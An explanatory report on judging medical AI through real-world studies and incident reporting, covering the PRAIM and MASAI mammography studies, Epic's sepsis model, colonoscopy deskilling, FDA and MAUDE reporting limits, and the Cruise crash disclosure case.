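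The main remaining bias is confounding by differences that the records do not capture. In a 2023 test of the method, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues used US insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. Their results correlated with those of the real trials at 0.82, and at 0.93 for the 16 trials they could copy most closely. Trials of AI may be harder to emulate, because insurance claims rarely show whether a clinician saw a program's output.

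### The PRAIM study in Germany

Breast screening is a good test of whether observational studies and trials agree, because researchers have completed a large study of each kind. In Germany's national programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the use of AI at 12 of the screening programme's sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The study, known as PRAIM, included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

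The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual one. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer.

Partway through the study, the researchers learned from radiologists that the choice of viewer was far from random. The worklist showed the "normal" tag before anyone opened an examination, and some radiologists read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to the old software for the rest. The AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once, and colleagues could not easily share markings between viewers at the conference. The AI group therefore received too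 many easy examinations, which made the AI look worse at finding cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis plan. They calculated propensity scores from the pair of radiologists who read each examination and the software's tag, and gave most weight to examinations that could plausibly have been in either group. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, about 8% more. After adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, or 17.6% more with AI. Adjustment changed the recall result even more, from a rate 16% higher with AI to one 2.5% lower.

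To test how well the correction worked, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo intervention that could have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8% (95% confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This is evidence against a very large bias, but it does not rule out a bias of 10%, which would be more than half of the reported increase in cancers found.

The safety net gives more direct evidence of how the AI helped. Radiologists saw its alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their minds in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader may have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations the software had tagged as normal.

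### The MASAI trial in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sent most examinations to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

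| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on AI use | Radiologists, for each examination | Random assignment |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Increase in cancers found (95% interval) | 18% (6% to 31%) | 29% (9% to 51%) |
| Change in recalls (95% interval) | −2.5% (−6.5% to 1.7%) | 8% (−1% to 17%) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | Not reported | 1.55 and 1.76 |

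Finding more cancers does not necessarily help women, because some of the extra ones would never have caused illness. A better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which screening missed and which are diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. These cancers tend to be more dangerous. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that the final ratio of interval cancer rates between the trial's groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

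The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly met this criterion. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the result as a 12% reduction. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer interval cancers were of aggressive types with AI (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive.

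The trial also reports higher sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI (80.5%) and 262 of 355 without (73.8%). Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones, so this increase is not strong evidence that screening missed fewer cancers. If screening with AI had found the same 338 cancers but the group had still had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement would have occurred with no reduction in interval cancers.

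### Where the two studies agree

In both PRAIM and MASAI, radiologists detected more cancers with AI without clearly recalling more women, and the studies' confidence intervals overlap widely. This agreement is encouraging, but the results are only loosely comparable because the studies used the AI in different ways. In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every examination, whereas in MASAI many examinations had only one reader.

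*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* is more sceptical of the observational evidence. It pools PRAIM with four smaller non-randomised studies and finds a 22% increase in detection, but rates that evidence as very low certainty under GRADE, compared with moderate certainty for MASAI alone. It argues that confounding probably explains why the non-randomised studies look more favourable than the trials. But the trials' pooled increase of 13% includes two studies that were not randomised in the same way as MASAI and used AI in other roles. MASAI's own increase, 29%, is larger than PRAIM's.

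The review also suggests that radiologists who opted for AI may have differed from those who did not. However, nearly all of the radiologists in PRAIM contributed examinations to both groups, so this was a smaller problem than their choice of which examinations to read with AI.

So far only the MASAI trial has shown whether AI-supported screening leaves more cancers to surface later. Eisemann and colleagues defer interval cancers to a follow-up of two to three years, but a count alone will not settle the question, because radiologists tended to use AI on examinations tagged normal. Women with such examinations should have fewer interval cancers whatever viewer the radiologist used. A 10% bias remaining after adjustment would be almost as large as the 12% difference in MASAI.

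MASAI also tested removing a reader in practice, whereas Eisemann and colleagues could only calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. They estimated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

Much of the increase in PRAIM came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. Radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, was not statistically significant. Some of the women with ductal carcinoma in situ may have had treatment they did not need. Sánchez notes that none of MASAI's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

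In November 2026, England launched a larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If half of them had AI-supported screening and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, a true ratio of 0.88 would give a confidence interval of about 0.78 to 0.99, which would be just enough to show a reduction.

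### The Epic sepsis model

Routine use can also expose a system that performs badly. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US maker of electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked its scores against the records of 27,697 patients and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

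Researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC) for Epic's sepsis model, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, much lower than the company had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

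Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers called "imprecise" in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Performance also varied so much between hospitals that one hospital's result was a poor guide to another's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations of this version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

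Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the company switched to a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital train the model on its own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the old version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients.

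The revision clearly improved prediction, but many alerts were still false. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

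The results also leave out some of the sickest patients. The model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, and on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Once doctors see the alerts, the alerts can also affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis. In the study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an organ was failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which turns the patient into a recorded case and makes the alert look correct. A useful alert can also look false if it leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived, which is evidence against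 a large effect. But the hospitals already used alerts from the old version, so both periods could contain the same bias.

Wong and colleagues found evidence that the fix improved prediction, but they did not measure whether the new model saved lives. A hospital would need to compare patients' outcomes before claiming more than better prediction. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

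### Polish colonoscopies without AI

Doctors who grow used to AI may perform worse when it is switched off. In colonoscopy, software can mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes become cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with the software, compared with 40.4% without it. The trial did not test whether the doctors' unaided skill changed.

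In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

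The date of the appointment determined whether doctors used AI in the later period, so they could not save it for difficult patients. But the main comparison was between an earlier period and a later one. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, which was 74% more than in the earlier period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment for age and sex did not capture. There was no centre without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway.

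Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later colonoscopies, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. A change in workload or patients could explain this, as could a loss of skill that the AI only partly offset. Three months of data are not enough to tell whether the decline lasted.

Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs further study, which seems right. A stronger study would follow the same doctors for longer and include centres that adopt AI later. Meanwhile, hospitals can check doctors' detection rates on days without AI, since doctors will have to work unaided whenever the software fails.

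### The Penda Health assistant

Penda's AI assistant is unusually well studied, with research on its advice, clinicians' errors and patients' recovery. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant at 15 clinics in Nairobi. This version checked each visit automatically, rather than only when the clinician pressed a button. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

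The reviewers worked from the clinicians' notes, which the assistant also prompted clinicians to improve, so better notes may make the care look better than it was. Korom and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in patients' reports of their recovery.

In their separate study of 1,469 visits, Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found harmful advice in 115 visits, and that a risk already present in the clinician's plan was fully removed in 118. These counts do not show that benefit and harm cancelled out, because cases differ in severity; one missed case of meningitis, for example, matters more than several unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

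The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in treatment failure, but this is compatible with the reduction in errors. Treatment seldom failed in either group, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the clinician makes a minor mistake.

### What the FDA accepts as real-world evidence

The FDA issued guidance on real-world evidence for medical devices in 2017 and updated it in December 2025. The guidance defines real-world data as routinely collected data about patients' health or care, from sources such as electronic records, insurance claims, registries and the devices themselves. Real-world evidence is what analysis of these data shows about a device's use, benefits and risks.

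Manufacturers can use such evidence to support a new device, a new use for an existing one, or monitoring after sale. The guidance does not require a particular study design, so the evidence can come from an observational study or from a randomised trial that collects its outcomes from routine records. The guidance does not lower the standard of proof for approval.

FDA reviewers ask whether the data are relevant and reliable. Data are relevant if they include the device, the outcome and the patient characteristics that could bias the comparison, and if they come from the kind of patients who will use the device. They are reliable if they are accurate, complete and traceable to their source. A hospital record that lists an AI product but not its version could be judged not relevant if the software has changed.

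Researchers should also write their protocol and analysis plan before they see the results. This can be difficult, as it was in PRAIM, where the researchers discovered the radiologists' habits only during data collection. A maker that changed its plan for a similar reason would have to explain the change and show that it had not picked the most favourable analysis.

Under the 2025 update, the FDA no longer always expects makers to submit identifiable data on individual patients, which many registries and insurers cannot release. Makers can therefore use more large databases, but FDA reviewers will have less chance to recheck individual cases. The agency has not yet settled how makers should track AI performance after sale, and in September 2025 it asked the public for methods that hospitals and companies already use.

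## How incident reports are made, what they miss and how to collect them

Outside studies, people learn of an AI system's failures mainly from incident reports. The largest public collection for medical devices is the FDA's MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). US law requires manufacturers to report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

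FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to work out how often an event occurs, whether it is becoming more common, or which of two devices is safer. These limits come from how people produce the reports.

### From event to database entry

Someone has to notice an event before anyone can report it. A broken infusion pump sounds an alarm, but a brain scan on which software missed a bleed looks like any other in the queue.

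To report an incident as a software problem, the person who notices it must also suspect the software. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to connect an event with a device as one reason for underreporting, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting. AI makes the connection harder because it often runs in the background. A doctor who sees an untreated bleed may blame a busy night shift without knowing that software had sorted the queue.

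Many people who do suspect a device never report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals about medical devices of all kinds. About 45% of respondents had encountered a harmful event involving a device, and about 17% had ever reported one. These figures come from different sets of studies with widely varying results, but they suggest that fewer than half of those who encounter such an event ever report one. The share of events reported is probably even lower, because someone who encountered ten events and reported one counts as having reported.

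Hospitals' internal reporting systems also miss most harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' records with hospitals' incident reports and found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Staff often had not thought of the unreported events as something to report.

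The reporter must next describe what happened, usually without access to the software's inputs, settings or version. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports about devices that use AI. The AI may have played a part in 108 of them (25%), but another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell.

Finally, the maker or other reporter picks codes for the type of problem, so that others can search the database. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum maintains a shared set of codes, with one broad category for both ordinary programs and AI. Its guide to the codes, IMDRF (2026), now includes a worked example of AI software failing on a chest X-ray.

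The losses before a report reaches the database multiply:

reports = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share linked to the software × share reported

Imagine a hospital that puts 60,000 scans a year through software with one dangerous failure per 1,000 scans. If staff notice half of the 60 failures, link 40% of those to the software and report a quarter of the rest, three reports result:

60,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 3

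If training raises the share that staff link to the software to 80%, the hospital receives six reports the next year, even though the software is no worse. If the maker also halves the failure rate, the number of reports falls back to three, and the hospital seems to have made no progress. These shares are invented, and a real hospital seldom knows any of them.

### AI devices in MAUDE

MAUDE has no field showing whether a device uses AI, so researchers search it for the names on a list of AI devices. Their totals depend heavily on which list they use. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023, in a dataset of 823 devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, a total of 489 events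 from 36 of the 691 devices it covers.

All these totals are tiny compared with the rest of the database. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports about software-only products from 2015 to 2019, against 5.1 million for all devices. The low count could mean that software seldom hurts anyone or that people seldom recognise it when it does.

Two products account for 63% of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor for home use (275). Babic and colleagues caution that the makers of these products may simply report more diligently than others. The glucose monitor's inclusion is also doubtful. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a set of 266 reports assembled by other researchers, who left out blood glucose meters because they found no sign of machine learning in the meters' approval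 documents.

#### Missing and ill-fitting entries

All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For devices in general, the figures were 90%, 22% and 13%. The missing locations matter especially for AI, because its performance varies between hospitals. Makers cannot always fill the gaps. In one case, the glucose monitor's maker noted that the user had refused to help find the fault.

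The categories were often wrong as well. Two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both people had used the glucose monitor, but neither family said it was involved. Another report concerned a service that calculates blood flow from heart scans. It gave a patient a reassuring result, and doctors later had to treat the patient urgently. The maker reported an injury but traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues consider the report misclassified. But the patient received a single result from a single product, and a reporting system that excluded every case involving human error would miss failures in how people and software work together.

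A low number of reports can hide a serious hazard. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

Some AI failures will not show up on a form that describes one event at a time, however conscientiously people fill it in. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. Nobody can call the prediction for any one healthy patient a malfunction, because even a correct 80% estimate leaves one patient in five healthy. The fault appears only when someone compares the 80 expected cases with the 30 real ones.

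#### Mechanical faults and misuse

The algorithm was seldom the main problem in the 266 reports, which were filed from 2015 to 2021. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of them, and most of the failures were mechanical, such as a scanner arm moving unexpectedly. Problems getting data into the device made up 82% of the total, and wrong or inaccurate results from an algorithm 9%.

Mistakes in using the devices caused only 18 of the events, but 10 of those 18 harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 events caused by the device itself. Events caused by use mistakes were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm. The ratio may partly reflect the reporting rules, because manufacturers must report certain malfunctions that hurt nobody, whereas a clinician may mention a misuse only after an injury.

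Five of the reports concerned people whose home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The device detects irregular rhythms but, as its label states, cannot detect heart attacks. At least one person delayed going to hospital because of the result. The maker attributed these events to user error. A designer might instead conclude that frightened people will read "normal" as "safe" and that the message needs changing. Makers filed 241 of the 266 reports, so they also supplied most of the explanations.

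#### Recalls without reports

Recalls offer an independent check on reporting, because a recall shows that a maker or regulator found a defect. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* compares recalls with reports in MAUDE and with safety notices that makers issued in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled AI devices, 22 had no entry in either source, and only 14 had a report in MAUDE.

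Reports were still informative. Makers recalled 14 of the 52 devices with a report in MAUDE (27%), but only 22 of the 826 with no entry in either source (2.7%). Some of those reports may have followed the recall, since the researchers counted any filed by August 2024. They also matched records by product name, which can miss entries. A report looks like a good reason to investigate a device, but the lack of one is poor evidence that the device is sound.

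Vague reports also deserve attention, because the faults they leave unexplained may be serious. Makers recalled 9 of the 18 devices with an entry coded as having insufficient information, though these numbers are small.

### Databases built from news stories

Most AI systems fall outside device law, and several organisations collect incidents involving them from public sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the main ones. Members of the public submit cases to the AI Incident Database, usually with links to news stories, and its editors decide which to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that searches the web for news coverage and classifies it automatically.

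An event enters these collections only if a journalist or campaigner finds it interesting, which depends on more than how harmful it was. When a Waymo car killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in October 2025, news organisations across the US covered it, although human drivers kill cats every day without any coverage. If hospital software misses a bleed, journalists may never hear of it, because the few people who know, perhaps three, all have a duty of confidentiality.

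A rising count of AI incidents could therefore mean that systems are failing more, that people are using them more, or that editors are more interested in such stories. Dividing the count by the number of users would correct only for increased use. News outlets also cover a failure less as it becomes familiar, so the count can fall while the harm continues.

Databases built from news reports can still show that a failure is possible, and they cover harms on which no regulator collects reports, such as fraud using faked voices. Wei and Heim mainly criticize the entries for often lacking the technical information needed to prevent a repeat. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and the companies that hold the logs are little involved.

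### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The next day, Cruise sent NHTSA the report that the Standing General Order required. It described the collision but left out the dragging, as did a second report within ten days. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings, staff tried to play the full video, which showed the dragging at the end, but did not mention the dragging themselves. A poor internet connection may have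 kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

Leaving the dragging out of the report hid a software fault and made the event look like only a crash that a human driver had started and that a driverless car could hardly have avoided. Engineers later found that the car had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over.

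California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 cars to change the software. In 2024 it agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, which also imposed extra reporting requirements. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

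Cruise reported on time, under a legal duty backed by fines, but its account was still misleading. The case does not show how often companies do this. Most omissions would be harder to discover, because few crashes involve several agencies and a badly injured survivor. Regulators can rely less on a company's wording by requiring the video and the car's data along with the written account, but they would need staff who can interpret the video and data.

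### Designing a reporting system

#### Mandatory or voluntary

A legal duty is the most reliable way to get incident reports from companies that would rather not file them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file about 90% of the FDA's medical device reports because the law requires it. They also cite evidence that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% after US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because the requirement made companies more careful.

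Companies can still exploit the wording of a reporting duty. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13% in states that closed the loophole. Mandatory rules also tend to cover only serious harm, so they provide little information about the far more common, less serious events.

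Voluntary systems can collect those events from the people who saw them, if those people know where to report them. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the maker and 10% told a public authority. A hospital might hear about more AI failures by adding one question about them to the form staff already use to report computer problems.

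Several reporting channels together can work very well. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reach the aviation authorities, through the main reporting system and at least ten others. But a bird strike leaves visible evidence, such as blood and dents. More channels would help less with a missed bleed that nobody has noticed.

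Wei and Heim found few reporting systems used for both punishment and learning. People who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes, so most industries run separate systems for the two purposes. Somebody then has to connect reports of the same event across the systems.

#### Confidentiality and protection from blame

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning to TWA.

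The FAA responded with a national programme for reporting such events, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, therefore took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends an account to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and an analyst may call with questions. NASA then removes the names, returns the slip that identifies the reporter and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. The FAA normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

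The system has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with finding hazards that no other source had revealed. But protecting reporters also limits what investigators can learn. Once NASA has returned the slip, they cannot go back to the reporter if a similar event makes an old report relevant. The offer of protection also encourages reports of some kinds of event more than others, so the reports cannot be used to measure how often anything happens.

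Copying the design does not guarantee the same result. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since these companies compete fiercely and already guard details of their models. Aviation also has strong unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

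US hospitals have a partial equivalent. A 2005 law lets them share reports with approved patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot force them to hand that material to someone who is suing. ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, runs one of these organisations. It can compare events from many hospitals and issue warnings, but patients, researchers and regulators cannot examine the underlying reports.

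NASA can usually leave out the airline because the hazard lies in a chart, a runway or a procedure that every pilot uses. A hazard in medical AI usually lies in one product, so a warning that does not name the product is nearly useless. It therefore makes sense to protect a nurse who admits ignoring an alert, but to publish the name of the software.

#### Thresholds and near misses

Near misses can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt, and they are much more common than harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

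A requirement to report every near miss would overwhelm an AI reporting system, because errors are part of normal operation. If scan software wrongly flags 5% of 60,000 scans a year, radiologists correct 3,000 errors, and the maker would learn nothing from 3,000 separate reports that it couldn't learn from a monthly total. It would be more useful to require reports only of errors that got past the person meant to catch them, or that someone caught only by luck. Staff would disagree about which cases qualify, so they would need examples.

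Regulators already apply a test of this kind to makers. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, requires them to report any incident that could lead to death or a serious decline in health if it happened again, and advises them to report when in doubt.

Vague reporting thresholds make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe car makers that had to give NHTSA documents about safety defects under unclear rules. The companies denied that there were defects, or that the defects affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same fault.

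Regulators can also handle large numbers of reports by letting makers report known problems in bulk. From the late 1990s the FDA allowed some makers to send periodic spreadsheets that the public could not see. Makers reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions that way in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 but has since granted new exemptions that allow bulk reports, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), an account of research published in *The BMJ*. In 38% of the bulk reports, makers entered only that there was insufficient information in the field for the device problem. Another 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

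Bulk reporting saves work when hundreds of events really are alike. It is riskier for AI because errors that look identical may have different causes, and a cluster in one hospital or patient group may be the only clue to what went wrong.

#### Deadlines

A late incident report cannot protect patients treated before it arrives. US device manufacturers have 30 days to report an event after learning of it. Researchers checked about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022 and found that 71% were on time, about 14% were late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, which is roughly the total if reports with missing or invalid dates are counted as late. Only about 600,000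 reports have dates showing that they were late, and more than 400,000 of those arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

Three makers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could prevent many late reports by acting against a few companies.

A day or two is too short a deadline for investigating a complex failure. Wei and Heim favour reporting in stages, with a brief notice soon after discovery and a fuller account later. The first notice will sometimes be wrong, so whoever runs the database has to make sure corrections replace it. Staged reporting would not have prevented Cruise's omission, because the company already knew about the dragging when it filed.

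#### Software version

If reports included the software version, investigators could see whether failures began with an update or stopped after a repair. The FDA's list of MAUDE fields includes model, lot and catalogue numbers, but no separate field for the software version. Reporters who know the version can mention it in the written account.

Incident reports often don't record the software version, partly because a nurse cannot tell which version was running on a remote server. A practical solution is for the software to record its version with every result, so that the hospital can copy it into the report. A version number by itself reveals very little to a competitor, although companies sometimes object that versions are a trade secret. A better objection is that frequent updates leave too few events per version to compare, much as they split a driverless fleet's mileage between versions.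 Investigators could still group versions that share the relevant component.

#### Exposure

Report counts, like crash counts, need a denominator. If one scan-reading product has 30 reports from 3 million scans and another has 10 from 100,000, the product with fewer reports has ten times the reporting rate.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals track harm and near misses per unit of use. Software can record each use, so the count should be easy to collect. Makers may resist sharing it because it reveals how well a product is selling. Regulators could publish it in broad ranges or after a delay.

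Rates based on exposure data can also look more precise than they are. If staff at one hospital report 50% of failures and staff at another report 5%, dividing by the number of scans leaves a tenfold error in the comparison. A smaller network with trained reporters can reduce this problem. The FDA already has one for devices in general, called MedSun, with more than 300 clinical facilities taking part, according to an FDA newsletter (2026). If each facility also counted its uses of an AI product, the network could produce much better rates than a national database of voluntary reports, but only for failures that staff can see.

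#### Independent investigation

Babic and colleagues want an independent party to examine serious injuries and deaths before manufacturers report them, so that fewer events are misclassified. That would delay the most important reports. Investigators could instead start from the manufacturer's first notice and correct the entry afterwards.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is a common model for incident investigation. It cannot fine anyone or issue rules, and companies help with its inquiries partly to gain access to the findings. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. The board blamed her inattention, but it also found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly. If Uber had investigated alone, it would have had less reason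 to look beyond the driver.

Investigations on this scale take a year or more, so no agency could investigate more than a handful of the FDA's two million yearly reports this way. Investigators also depend on companies for logs and help in reading them. A sensible programme would investigate a few serious or puzzling events, and perhaps a random sample of ordinary ones to check how accurate the reports are. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving cars to prevent repeats rather than assign blame.

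### Current rules

| Rules | Usual deadline for makers | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | 30 days | 5 days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
| EU medical devices | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a serious threat to public health |
| Medical devices in Great Britain | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a serious threat to public health |
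| High-risk AI under the EU AI Act | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The main recent change in the US is to how people access reports. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which will combine its databases for drugs, devices, food and other products and publish reports in real time. The agency planned to move MAUDE into it by the end of May, but MAUDE was still supplying data for July, judging by *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026). In its announcement, the FDA promised better search tools but mentioned no new information about software versions or exposure. Faster publication will help only with events that somebody has reported and described properly.

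Great Britain tightened its rules for medical device makers in June 2025. They must now have a plan for monitoring each device after sale, look for trends in less serious incidents and report serious ones within 15 days. Hospitals are not covered by these rules, and in guidance for health organisations that adopt AI, the MHRA calls reporting essential but not legally required. A maker can't report an event that no hospital has told it about, so reporting under the stricter rules still depends on hospitals coming forward voluntarily.

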